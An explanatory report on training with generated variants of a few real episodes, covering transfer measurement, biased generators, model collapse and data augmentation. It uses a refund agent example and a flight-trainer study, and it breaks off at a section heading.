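# Learning from a few real episodes by generating nearby scenarios, and whether the practice transfers to reality

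## Practising around a single real episode: the idea and how transfer is measured

Machine learning fits a program to examples of a task so that it can handle new ones. It works best with a great many examples, but often only a few are available. A robotics group may have ten demonstrations of a person loading a dishwasher, and a company may have one log of the day its software paid the wrong customer. A common response is to generate many cases that resemble each recorded one and train on those too. Engineers crop and recolour photographs, rebuild a kitchen inside a physics simulator, or have a language model play a customer. These techniques developed in separate fields, but they all assume that practice on invented cases close to a real one will improve performance on real cases nobody has yet recorded. This sometimes works well, but sometimes the system ends up worse than one trained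 only on the few real cases.

Organisations face the same shortage. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways they learn when "history is not generous with experience". They can study the rare event in more detail, or they can simulate experience by working through near-histories (what almost happened) and hypothetical histories (what might have happened). These methods would be useful in aviation, where accidents are so few that an industry learning only from rare events would seldom learn, as the Flight Safety Foundation noted in *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022). But March and colleagues cautioned that the methods are not guaranteed to produce valid knowledge or improve performance. People can also draw the wrong lesson from near-histories. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people who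 had information about a near miss then chose a riskier option because the risk felt smaller to them.

### What one episode leaves open

Suppose a shop uses a language model agent that can look up customers and issue refunds. A customer named Maria Lopez asks for £40 back, but the shop has two customers with that name. The agent searches by name, takes the first record listed, and refunds the wrong Maria Lopez. The shop wants to prevent this from happening again to any customer.

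To see why that is hard with one log, put a number on each outcome. Say that paying the wrong person costs 100, a needless question to the customer costs 1, and anything else costs nothing. Write ℓ(f, z) for this cost, or loss, when the agent follows rule f in case z. The *empirical risk* of a rule is its average loss over the n real cases in hand:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f, z₁) + … + ℓ(f, zₙ)]

The shop cares about a different quantity, the loss it should expect in deployment:

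R(f) = the average of ℓ(f, z) over cases z drawn from P,

where P is the stream of requests that customers will actually send. The shop can compute R̂ and cannot compute R. With thousands of representative cases the two will usually be close for any one rule, and training can safely drive down the first in order to lower the second. With one case they can have almost nothing to do with each other.

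Assume that 2% of requests come from a customer who shares a name with exactly one other, that the right record is equally likely to come first or last, and that the agent handles everything else perfectly. Four rules then compare like this:

| Rule | Loss on the recorded episode | Expected loss per request in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first record (the original behaviour) | 100 | 1.00 |
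| Take the last record | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always ask for an order number | 0 | 0.98 |
| Ask only when the search returns more than one record | 0 | 0 |

Taking the last record fully corrects the recorded mistake but is useless in deployment. Asking everybody is barely better, since it replaces a rare, expensive error with a constant small nuisance. Only the last rule captures the lesson, but the episode gives no reason to prefer it, because three of the four rules have zero empirical risk. The learning method's inductive bias therefore determines which rule is learned. Sillier rules, such as refusing refunds of exactly £40 or refusing anyone called Maria, fit just as well. A learner flexible enough to fit the episode can also fit its incidental details, such as the name, the amount and the order of the list.

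More real episodes would help, but it matters which ones. The agent always pays the first record, so it makes a mistaken refund only when the right record comes last. Ten more logs of these mistakes would all fit the rule "take the last record", and they would also fit "ask everybody". To rule out the first rule, the shop needs cases in which the right record came first, and to rule out the second, it needs cases in which a question was unnecessary, but a file of failures contains neither kind.

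### Seeds, variants and neighbourhoods

The logged refund is a *real episode*, or *seed*: one recorded case from the world, from which someone makes others. A *variant*, or adjacent scenario, is a generated case that changes some features of the seed and keeps the rest. Here are four:

- Two customers share the name Wei Chen, and the refund is £310.
- The customer wants a new delivery address, which the agent sets with a different tool, and two customers share the name.
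- Two customers are called Maria Lopez, but the right record comes first.
- Only one customer is called Maria Lopez.

In the first three variants, the agent should still ask which customer it is dealing with. These variants keep the lesson but change the incidental details, so a rule that depends on the name Maria or the amount £40 starts to fail. The third is a near miss of the kind Dillon and Tinsley studied. The agent's old habit would have paid the right person by luck, and training that scored only this outcome would reward the habit. The luck averages out only across many such variants, with the right record sometimes first and sometimes last.

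The fourth variant looks most like the seed, but its correct answer is to pay without asking. If whatever makes the variants copies the seed's answer ("ask") onto this one, it trains the agent to pester people. With the right answer attached, this is the most useful variant on the list because it is the only one that trains the agent not to ask everybody. Much of the difficulty of the method is knowing which changes preserve the answer. The seed alone doesn't provide that knowledge, so a person or another program has to supply it.

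The *generator* makes the variants. It may be a fixed transformation (such as swapping a name for another from a list), a physics simulator, a learned model of an environment, or a language model instructed to write similar cases. A seed's *neighbourhood* is the distribution of variants the generator produces from that seed. The *deployment distribution*, P in the formula above, is the distribution of cases the agent will meet in real use.

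It is easy to overlook how often each kind of case occurs. A generator might give half its variants a shared name, compared with 2% in the shop. This hardly matters for an agent that can see how many records the search returned, because the same rule is best at any mixture. If the search tool returns only its top match, however, the agent can't tell whether a name is shared. In the neighbourhood, paying without asking then costs 25 per request on average and always asking costs 0.5, while in the shop the figures are 1.00 and 0.98. Practice would teach the agent that paying without asking costs fifty times as much as asking, when in reality the two cost about the same. Any difference between the neighbourhood and the deployment distribution that affects what the system learns is a *gap*, so the difference in frequency is a gap for the second agent but not for the first.

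*Rehearsal* is training on generated variants, either alone or together with real episodes. *Transfer* is the improvement that rehearsal causes on real cases outside the training set. Both the improvement on such cases and its cause are hard to establish.

### What counts as evidence of transfer

After rehearsal the agent will almost certainly do well on more variants, which shows that training worked in the narrow sense but is only weak evidence that the agent will do well with customers. The shop has to test the agent on real requests that it set aside before generating any variants. If it makes fifty variants of an episode and then tests on that episode, the agent has already practised on near copies of the test. The test also needs ordinary requests alongside the awkward ones, or an agent that asks everybody will get full marks. At a rate of 2%, the shop has to go through about 2,500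 logs to find 50 real requests with a shared name.

Improvement on real cases still does not show that the variants helped, because training on the seeds alone might have produced it. The shop therefore needs a *real-only baseline*, which is the same learner trained on the same real episodes without the variants. The agent as it was before any training is much easier to beat, but beating it shows only that the seeds and variants together helped.

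The comparison must also be fair to the baseline. An agent trained on a thousand variants usually gets a thousand more model updates too, and often more tuning by engineers. The usual remedy is to give both agents equal training, but when there are very few seeds, a thousand passes over a single episode may teach the baseline that episode's accidental details and make it look worse than it needs to. It is fairer to give both agents the same budget and let each stop at its best point, as measured on real cases used in neither training nor the final test.

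Finally, the test cases must not come from the generator that made the practice material. A language model might, for example, always give its two Maria Lopezes different postcodes. The agent would learn to ask for a postcode, and it would pass a thousand fresh test cases from the same model. But if a father and son with the same name wrote in from the same house, a postcode would not tell them apart. The score could not reveal this problem, because cases like theirs were missing from both the training set and the test set. A test set from a second generator gives some protection, though two language models may well share a habit like this one.

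### Putting a number on it

Transfer can be expressed as the number of extra real episodes the variants are worth. To measure this, an experimenter trains the learner on real episodes alone, in growing numbers, and records its error on the real test at each size. The experimenter then trains it on n real episodes plus the variants, and finds the number n′ of real episodes that would have given the same error without them. The variants are worth n′ − n real episodes. If 20 real shared-name cases plus 2,000 variants do as well as 60 real cases, the variants are worth 40 real cases, or one fiftieth of a case each. An imperfect generator normally limits this figure, however many variants it makes.

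The measure is intuitive, but it needs the long curve of real-only results, which someone short of real data does not have. Researchers get round this by starting with a large real dataset and hiding most of it, which the shop cannot do.

Flight training has a measure for a different situation, where every learner will eventually reach the standard and the question is how much training that takes. The *transfer effectiveness ratio* is the number of real training hours saved per hour in the simulator. If students with no simulator time need Y₀ hours in the aircraft, and students with X simulator hours need Yₓ, the ratio is (Y₀ − Yₓ)/X. This cumulative version averages the saving over all the simulator time. The incremental version applies the same calculation to only the latest block of simulator hours, which makes it useful for deciding whether to continue.

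In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) randomly assigned beginners on a private pilot course at the University of Illinois to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1 ground trainer, alongside instruction in a Piper Cherokee light aircraft. They then counted the hours each student had flown in the Cherokee by the time they passed the final flight check.

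| Hours in the trainer | Students who passed | Mean hours in the aircraft | Hours saved against no trainer | Cumulative ratio | Incremental ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 45.42 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 13 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than five hours in the air, while the last four saved about forty minutes. Students with 11 hours in the trainer practised for longer in total than those with none (48.9 hours against 45.4), which is what a cumulative ratio below 1 means. The trainer can still save money if its hours are cheap enough. With an instructor, it cost $16 an hour and the aircraft $22, so another hour in the trainer was worth its cost only if it saved at least 16/22, or 0.73, of an hour in flight. Povenmire and Roscoe put the break-even point between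 the fourth and fifth hours.

The same calculation can give a very different result for a software agent. If a carefully reviewed real case costs the shop £20 and a variant costs a penny, a variant pays for itself if it saves one two-thousandth of a real case. At that price, even very weak transfer is worth having, as long as it is positive.

The flight study meets the standards above well, with a control group, random assignment and a final test in a real aircraft. Its numbers are less certain than they appear in the table, because the averages include only students who passed. The pass rate was 93% in the 3-hour group and 59% in the 11-hour group. Differences that large would arise by chance about half the time in groups this small. But if the students who dropped out were mostly the slow ones, the 11-hour average is skewed towards faster learners, and the true saving at 11 hours is even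 smaller than the table shows.

The strength of the statistical evidence also depends on how the savings are measured. The differences in time to pass the check look very reliable (p = 0.0014, where p is the probability of differences at least this large if the trainer had no effect). But the semester calendar squeezed everyone's check into a narrow window, so the researchers also fitted a line to each student's scores over the course and worked out when it crossed the passing standard. The average savings were almost the same, 4.59, 6.22 and 7.19 hours, but individual students varied much more and p rose to 0.29. Povenmire and Roscoe had "little doubt" that the pattern would recur. Diminishing returns are very plausible, and both measures show them, but 46 students are too few to determine the exact shape of the curve.

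The ratio also depends on more than the trainer itself. The same two researchers had tested the same model in 1969, when 11 hours in it saved 11.0 hours of flight. The comparable figure in 1972 was 7.2 hours. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers suspected that conditions in 1972 were responsible. By then the trainers were often out of order and the instructors had lost patience with them. The autumn weather was also fine, so students flew first and did much of their ground practice after most of their dual flight instruction was over.

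## What generated examples can add, and what their errors cost

A variant contains the information in its seed plus whatever its generator adds. If the shop writes a script that replaces "Maria Lopez" with names from a list, the script adds only the fact that the name doesn't affect the right decision. A physics simulator adds the laws of motion. A language model adds a great deal from its training text about how customers write and complain. Running any of these for longer produces more cases but no new facts about the shop's customers. The extra cases can still help, because most learners need many examples to learn a rule such as "ignore the name."

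Information can also enter through a *verifier*, a check independent of the generator that accepts or rejects each variant. Suppose 30% of the shop's variants carry the wrong answer, and a check against payment records passes 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Only about 9% of the variants that pass are then wrong. All of that improvement comes from the payment records, and asking the same language model for a second opinion might have added nothing. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that training on ever more synthesised data requires this sort of verification. Checking is also more useful for some examples than for others. Amin and colleagues (2025) found in *Escaping Collapse* that language models improved when labelling effort went to the most challenging examples.

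### What a biased generator is worth

The trade-off is easiest to see when the shop has only one number to learn, such as how many minutes customers wait on average for a reply before they give up. Suppose it has n real waiting times and m simulated ones, both with variance s². The simulated times are d minutes too long on average, so d is the generator's bias.

The average of the real times has an expected squared error of s²/n. The average of the simulated times has an error of d² + s²/m, and only the second part shrinks as m grows. If the shop gives weight α to the simulated average and 1 − α to the real one, and the two sets are independent, the combined error is

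α²(d² + s²/m) + (1 − α)² s²/n.

The weight that minimises this is

α* = (s²/n) / (s²/n + d² + s²/m),

and with that weight the error becomes

s² / (n + s²/(d² + s²/m)).

Real cases alone would give an error of s²/n. The simulated set therefore has the same effect as adding s²/(d² + s²/m) real cases, which never exceeds s²/d², however large m becomes. With s² = 1, ten real cases and a thousand simulated ones, the error from the real cases alone is 0.100.

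| Bias d (minutes) | Worth in real cases | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error if all cases count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 0.71 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.072 | 0.246 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.981 |

If the simulator is biased by twelve seconds, a thousand generated cases are worth only 24 real ones. If it is biased by one minute, they are worth a single real case, and a shop that simply pools them with its real cases gets about ten times the error it would have had without the simulator.

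Equal pooling increases the error when d² exceeds s²/n + s²/m, which here means a bias above 0.32 minutes. That threshold falls as the number of real cases grows. Adding a thousand cases from the simulator with a 0.2-minute bias cuts the error by more than half when there are ten real cases, but raises it from 0.010 to 0.034 when there are a hundred.

The best weight depends on d, which the shop doesn't know. It can estimate d by comparing the two averages, but with ten real cases that estimate has a standard error of 0.32 minutes, larger than the 0.2 it might be trying to detect. The shop wants simulated cases because it has few real ones, but having few real ones also makes it hard to know how far to trust the simulation. A weight that is too low is safer than one that is too high, since any weight below twice the best one still beats real data alone. If the shop assumes a bias of 0.2 when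 the truth is 1, it uses a weight of 0.71 and its error rises to 0.51. If it assumes 1 when the truth is 0.2, its error is 0.083, which is higher than it could have been but still lower than with real data alone.

### More variants or more seeds

This calculation assumed that the simulated cases were independent of the real ones, but variants are not independent because they inherit whatever is unusual about their seeds. If the ten recorded customers happen to be impatient, a thousand variants will be impatient too.

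To separate the two effects, suppose each waiting time is the overall average plus a part that belongs to the customer, with variance T between seeds, and an incidental part (the hour, the wording of the last message) with variance W within a seed. Give the shop a perfect generator that keeps the customer and redraws the incidental part correctly. With k seeds and m cases around each, counting the seed itself as one of the m, the error is

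T/k + W/(km).

If T = 0.8 and W = 0.2, ten seeds alone give an error of 0.1. Adding a hundred variants of each seed lowers the error to 0.08, and more variants cannot lower it further. Twenty seeds without variants give 0.05. The thousand variants therefore reduce the error about as much as two and a half more real episodes would.

The result depends heavily on how much of the real variation the generator can redraw. If the two variances are swapped, so that T = 0.2 and W = 0.8, the same variants reduce the error to 0.021, as low as 48 seeds would give. Even the modest gain in the first case requires information that the recorded number doesn't contain, namely how much of a seven-minute wait was due to the hour. If the generator merely scatters new times around seven minutes, their average is still seven, and the error stays at 0.1 no matter how many it makes.

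A generator can get past the T/k limit if it can produce new customers as well as new circumstances for the recorded ones. A language model is trained on text by far more than ten impatient people, and a physics simulator can compute how a heavy plate falls even if every demonstration used a light one. Such cases act partly as additional seeds. But the generator determines their distribution, so any bias d returns, and the ceiling of s²/d² applies again. The bias is exactly zero only when the outside knowledge is exactly right, as it is for a transformation that is a true symmetry of the task.

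### Four kinds of gap

The number d stands for several faults that need different fixes. The simplest is a *missing case*, such as the father and son at one address who don't appear in any variant. More output from the same generator won't help, and neither will reweighting the existing variants.

*Wrong frequencies* are easier to correct. In the earlier example, half the variants had a shared name, compared with 2% of real requests. If the shop knows both figures, it can give each shared-name variant a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each of the others 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The average costs of paying without asking and of always asking then return to their true values for the agent that cannot see duplicate records. A verifier can create the same fault unnoticed, for instance by rejecting difficult variants more often than easy ones.

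*Wrong consequences* arise when the generated world responds to the agent's action differently from how the real one would. Suppose every simulated customer answers the agent's question, but one real customer in twenty gives up when asked, which costs the shop 40. Each question then costs an extra 2 on average. Always asking, which looked slightly better than paying without asking, now costs about 3 per request and is clearly worse. Over a long conversation, one wrong response can also lead the agent into situations that real customers would never have produced.

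The last fault is a *wrong label*, where the situation is realistic but the answer attached to it is incorrect. For example, copying the answer "ask" onto a variant with only one Maria Lopez produces a wrong label. Fixing a wrong label or a wrong consequence requires outside evidence about the right answer or the real response. Weighting the variants doesn't help on its own unless the shop already knows which ones are faulty.

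### What a gap can cost at worst

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied a closely related problem, in which a classifier has plenty of labelled data from one source but must perform well on another. Their theory limits how much worse the classifier can do after the move. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides, gives one version of the bound. In the notation used here it is

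R(f̂) ≤ min R_G(f) + 2C√(V/m) + L + D,

and it holds with high probability. The left side is the error rate in deployment of f̂, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on m generated cases. On the right, min R_G(f) is the lowest error rate that any rule the learner can choose would reach on the generator's own distribution. The next term covers the luck of the sample. C is a constant and V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the learner's set of rules is. L is how often the generator's label differs from the true one, averaged over generated cases. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the generator and reality assign to any one group of cases.

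Generating more variants shrinks the second term but doesn't change L or D. L accounts for wrong labels, and D accounts for missing cases and wrong frequencies. The bound has no separate term for wrong consequences because it covers single answers, not sequences of actions.

The bound is a worst case and can be very loose. With the shared-name frequencies above, D is at least 0.48, so the bound allows 48 extra errors in every hundred requests, yet the agent that can see how many records a search returned would make no extra errors. A large value on the right-hand side of the bound is therefore not evidence of harm, though a small one is reassuring. The shop could not calculate L or D from generated cases, because both depend on the real ones.

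In the same line of research, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues gave error bounds for training on a weighted combination of a large inaccurate dataset and a small accurate one. Ben-David and colleagues derived a bound that, with the best weighting, is always at least as tight as one for training only on the accurate data, though a tighter bound does not ensure a lower actual error.

### Choosing the proportion

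*Co-training* means training on real and generated data together in a chosen proportion. Robotics groups usually find the proportion by trying several, but Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) tried to predict it in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*. Their "surrogate" data can come from any source other than the one that matters, including a generative model. They minimise (1 − α) times the average loss on real data plus α times the average loss on surrogate data. The waiting-time calculation above is a one-number version of their opening example.

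For more complicated models they propose an approximate law for the error above the lowest achievable level:

α²B + [α²G^(1/β) + (1 − α)²A^(1/β)]^β.

A is the excess error from training on the real data alone. B is the excess error that would remain after training on unlimited surrogate data alone, and G is the part of the surrogate-only error that more surrogate data would remove. The exponent β comes from fitting a curve to the results of training on real data alone. When β = 1, this is the waiting-time formula, with B = d², G = s²/m and A = s²/n. In principle, an engineer can train on each source separately, estimate these quantities, and predict the best mixture without testing every mixture.

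The predictions fitted well across quite varied tests. Jain and colleagues combined IMDB film reviews with reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or Goodreads, one image collection with another that shared none of its classes, and gene-expression data from 3,580 female cancer patients with data from 3,640 male patients. The surrogate data generally reduced the error on the original task when their weight was well chosen, but weighting them equally with the original data sometimes increased it.

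But none of those real-data tests used variants made from the seeds. Jain and colleagues assume that surrogate cases are independent of the real ones, so they treat data augmentation as a separate problem. With variants, the T/k limit also applies. They also had plenty of real data for choosing α. In the film-review experiment, they set aside 10,000 IMDB reviews for validation, far more real data than a shop with ten logs has.

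They found that surrogate data can help even when it is unrelated to the task. In a simulation, they made the surrogate coefficients perpendicular to the true ones, so that the two sources had no systematic relationship, and adding surrogate data still reduced the error. They trace this to Stein's paradox, a result about estimating three or more averages at once. Moving all the estimates a carefully chosen distance towards any fixed point reduces their total expected error, because it adds a little bias but removes more error from noise.

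This kind of gain is real, but it doesn't come from knowledge in the surrogate data. In the simulation, the true and surrogate coefficients both had length 1, and zero was closer to the true coefficients than the surrogate ones were. The model used only a very small penalty for large coefficients. A stronger penalty, which pulls the estimates towards zero, would probably have done at least as well without surrogate data. A baseline trained only on real data therefore needs a well-tuned penalty before an improvement can be credited to the generator.

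Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, also treat synthetic data as a pull towards the generator's answers. They analyse kernel regression, a method for fitting smooth curves, and bound its error by the sum of two terms. The first falls as the synthetic weight rises, because the model depends less on noise in its few real examples. The second rises with the synthetic weight and with the mismatch between generator and reality. The sum is U-shaped, so there is a best ratio of synthetic to real data. A more general theorem gives the same shape for other learners, measuring the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far the generated cases would have to move to match the real distribution). If that distance is zero, the best synthetic weight is 1.

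In Shidani and colleagues' formula, if the mismatch stays fixed, the best amount of synthetic data grows roughly sixfold when the real data grows tenfold. The best ratio of synthetic to real data therefore falls, but far more gradually than in the waiting-time example, where it falls in proportion to 1/n. Part of the reason is that they minimise an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself. They also treat the synthetic data as unlimited, because the usual finite-sample analysis gave a bound that was lowest with either no synthetic data or as much as possible. They report U-shaped curves on standard photographs and on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, so the shape is better supported than any particular ratio.

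### Why the best weight can be large or close to zero

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They analyse linear regression, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of q inputs. Real and synthetic examples have the same kinds of inputs, but the synthetic labels follow slightly different coefficients. Write d² for the average squared difference this makes to a label, N for the total number of examples, and p for the synthetic fraction. If every example counts equally and N is much larger than q, the error is approximately

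s²q/N + p²d².

With q = 1, this is the pooled error from the waiting-time example. The first term vanishes as the dataset grows, but the second remains however much data is added, as long as p stays the same. Dohmatob and colleagues call this persistent error strong model collapse, and they warn that it can occur with as little as one synthetic example in a thousand.

At one in a thousand, however, the floor is only a millionth of d². With 100 coefficients and s² and d² both equal to 1, the ordinary error shrinks to the size of the floor only at 100 million examples. At one in ten, it does so at 10,000. The result matters a great deal for very large training sets, but much less for a shop with a few dozen logs.

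Dohmatob and colleagues' evidence from language models is also less complete than their theory. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on simple children's stories, used it to generate more, and then trained new models on mixtures of the original and generated stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. They expect a plateau with more data but did not observe one, although small networks trained on handwritten digits did level off. Their theory also implies that synthetic data harms larger models more in many settings, though not all.

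How can this be squared with Jain and colleagues, who find a useful weight for surrogate data in almost every setting? In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Dohmatob and colleagues tested weighted training directly. With 10,000 real examples and 100 coefficients, the best synthetic weight was close to zero, so in effect they should have thrown the synthetic data away. The waiting-time formula gives both answers. Here it is with d = 0.2, s² = 1 and as many generated cases as real ones:

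| Real cases | Error, real only | Error, all cases equal | Best weight | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.42 | 0.058 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.01050 | 0.024 | 0.00098 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.01005 | 0.002 | 0.00010 |

The best weight is never exactly zero, so well-weighted generated data always helps at least a little. The best weight equals the share of the real-only error that the generated data removes, which is 42% with ten real cases and 0.25% with 10,000. The two results are compatible because Jain and colleagues ask what weight is best for a given amount of real data, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues let the real data grow while the bias stays fixed. For learning from a few episodes, the top of the table is more relevant, provided that someone can estimate the weight.

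The floor also depends on the order in which real and synthetic examples are used. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, study stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a model slightly after each example or small batch. They assume a single pass through the data and synthetic examples that pair real inputs with labels from a biased model. They prove that when real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, the error settles at a floor of the order of p²d², in line with the earlier result. When all the synthetic examples come first, the floor disappears, because the synthetic stage only sets the starting point and each later update on real data removes some of the error it left behind.

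This does not make synthetic practice free. Li and Zou work out exactly when it helps in a model with a single coefficient. The synthetic stage improves the final result only if

d² + s²/m < (starting error)²,

where s² is the noise in the synthetic labels and the starting error is the distance of the untrained coefficient from the truth. The left side is again the generated set's own error. If the coefficient starts 1 away from the truth, a generator with a bias of 0.2 helps after as few as two synthetic examples. If it starts only 0.1 away, perhaps because of earlier training, that generator makes it worse however many examples it supplies. A model that is already good at the task needs a correspondingly better generator. More real data shrinks the difference in either direction, so the order of training matters less for the final error when real examples are plentiful, and with very few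 of them the second stage may not have enough updates to undo the generator's mistakes.

Li and Zou saw the same general pattern in an image classifier and a small language-model experiment, but their proofs cover only linear models. Their analysis, like that of Dohmatob and colleagues, models only one of the four gaps, wrong labels. Training on real data last would not obviously help with a case missing from both the generated and the real data.

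### Generators that learn from their own output

"Model collapse" more often refers to a repeated process in which each new model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose the shop estimates its average waiting time from k real cases, simulates k new ones around that estimate, discards the old cases and estimates again. Each round adds another s²/k to the error, so the tenth estimate has ten times the error of the first.

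Keeping the old data limits the error. If the shop adds each new batch to the earlier data instead of replacing it, the i-th estimate adds only s²/(ki²) to the error, because each batch is a smaller share of the total. The error is 1.55 times the original after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65 times. Researchers still disagree about how serious the danger is in practice. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues contrast warnings about a web full of synthetic text with work suggesting that careful data management avoids collapse. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, prove that mixing in fresh real data at every round can also prevent collapse in linear regression with more coefficients than examples.

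Keeping everything prevents collapse, but the shop that does so still ends up with a larger error than it had from its k real cases, because the simulator was trained only on those cases. Dohmatob and colleagues found something similar when they repeatedly replaced the synthetic labels with the latest model's predictions. With half the data real, five rounds restored the normal rate of improvement, but the result was consistently worse than training on the real half alone. The procedure also needs a supply of real data that grows at least as fast as the synthetic data, which a shop with one log does not have.

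## Altering examples while keeping their labels

The oldest generators apply a fixed rule to a recorded example, such as mirroring a photograph or replacing one customer's name with another. Because they learn nothing from data, they can't drift the way a model trained on its own output can. They can still produce wrongly labeled examples if whoever chose the rule misjudged which changes preserve the correct label.

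### From points to neighbourhoods

Training on the empirical risk amounts to assuming that the recorded cases are the only ones that will ever occur. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000), replaced each recorded case with a distribution of cases around it. If seed zᵢ consists of an input xᵢ (a photograph or a request) and a label yᵢ (the right answer), and N(zᵢ) is its neighbourhood, the two risks are

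R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f, z₁) + … + ℓ(f, zₙ)]

R_vic(f) = (1/n) · [average of ℓ(f, z) over N(z₁) + … + average of ℓ(f, z) over N(zₙ)].

The second is the *vicinal risk*. In practice, the training program draws a new variant each time it returns to a seed, which over many passes has nearly the same effect as computing these averages.

The simplest neighbourhood adds random noise ε, with variance σ² in every direction, to the input and keeps the label. For a linear model that predicts w·x + b, the average squared error over the noise is

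(w·x + b − y)² + σ²|w|².

Training on endless noisy copies is the same as training on the originals with a penalty on large coefficients, a method called ridge regression. The copies add no knowledge of the subject, so the gain from them should disappear when the comparison is a model trained only on the real examples with a well-tuned penalty.

Adding noise of a single width to the training examples made little difference when Chapelle and colleagues tried it on breast-cancer data with 30 measurements per case. With ten training examples, a well-tuned support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) had an error rate of 11.1%, and training with the noise gave 10.8%. Widening the noise around isolated examples and narrowing it where examples were dense lowered the rate to 9.6%. With 80 examples, the three error rates were 4.0%, 3.9% and 3.7%.

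### True and false symmetries

A neighbourhood can be wider in some directions than in others. A handwritten digit can move several pixels to the left and remain the same digit, so its neighbourhood can extend far in that direction. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) analyses the benefits of using such transformations. It defines data as exactly invariant under a group of transformations if a transformed example and its label have the same joint distribution as an untransformed example and its label.

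Let h(z) be anything that training computes from an example, such as the loss or the direction of the next update, and let h̄(z) be its average over all the transformed versions of z. Each version has the same distribution as the original, so h̄ has the same mean as h, and averaging introduces no bias. The variance splits into two parts:

variance of h = variance of h̄ + average variance of h among the versions of one example.

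Averaging removes the second part. Mirroring, for example, gives two versions of each photograph. If h has variance s² and its values on the two versions have correlation ρ, their average has variance s²(1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.5 that is 0.75s², so for this purpose 100 photographs and their mirror images are as good as 133 unmirrored photographs. At ρ = 1 mirroring adds nothing. The remaining variance is the T/k limit again, because a mirrored photograph still shows the same cat.

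Few symmetries of real data are exact. Mirroring a street scene, for example, makes the signs unreadable and moves the traffic to the other side of the road. Chen and colleagues show that averaging over an approximate symmetry still reduces variance but adds a bias, which depends on the Wasserstein distance between the data and their transformed copies. Whether augmentation helps overall depends on how noisy the result would have been without it.

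Assuming a symmetry that doesn't hold does more damage. Tilting a handwritten 6 by ten degrees leaves it a 6, but half a turn makes it a 9. Suppose a programmer turns each training digit upside down with probability 0.1 and keeps its label. If sixes and nines are equally common, a tenth of the training images that look like a 6 are labeled 9, and the best classifier still labels them 6, but with less confidence. Suppose instead there are 1,000 nines and 100 sixes. The images that look like a 6 are then 90 upright sixes and 100 upturned nines, so the best classifier for the training set labels them all 9. On real digits in the same proportions, it gets every nine right and every six wrong, yet its overall accuracy is 91%.

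More rotated copies would not help, because they would have the same proportions. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun prove more generally, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), that if a transformation changes the true answer but the training label stays the same, a model flexible enough to fit its training set perfectly must be biased.

### How many photographs an alteration is worth

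Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured how many extra real examples an augmentation is equivalent to, which is the n′ − n from the first part of this report. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on subsets of CINIC-10, a collection of about 200,000 small pictures in ten classes. They trained it with and without each alteration and fitted a curve of accuracy against dataset size in each case.

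The strongest alteration tested, TrivialAug, applies a random choice from 14 changes of colour and geometry on top of crops and flips. At 50,000 real pictures, it helped as much as adding about 100,000 more. With more real pictures, its benefit fell faster than that of any gentler method. Horizontal flips alone helped less on small datasets but kept helping up to about 350,000 pictures, though that figure comes from extending the fitted curve well beyond the data. The waiting-time formula predicts this pattern for a biased generator.

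Geiping and colleagues tested the bias directly by replacing each picture with a single altered version, keeping the number of examples the same, and found that accuracy fell. With two or four altered versions of each picture, variety outweighed the bias, and this small fixed set gave most of the benefit of unlimited alteration.

The result changed when the test pictures came from a different source than the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures look almost the same but were processed slightly differently, replacing each training picture with one altered version helped once there were more than 75,000 of them. On a version of CIFAR-10 with added corruptions, one altered copy of each picture helped more than almost any number of additional clean pictures. Alterations that make the training set less like its source can make it more like the data the model will be used on, so a figure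 such as "100,000 extra pictures" applies only to the test set used to measure it.

Some of the benefit does not come from symmetry. In another experiment, Geiping and colleagues took one picture from each of ten classes and defined each class as all the rotations of its picture. No rotation can produce a mirrored or cropped picture, so flips and crops gave the network training examples that could not appear in the test. Both still reduced its errors, crops by a large margin. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to the extra randomness, which makes training favour solutions that still work when the network's parameters change slightly. On small and medium datasets, networks with flip symmetry built in but no flipped training pictures also did worse than networks trained with augmentation, though they caught up on large datasets. A rise in accuracy after adding variants therefore doesn't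 show that the variants were realistic.

### Better on average, worse for some classes

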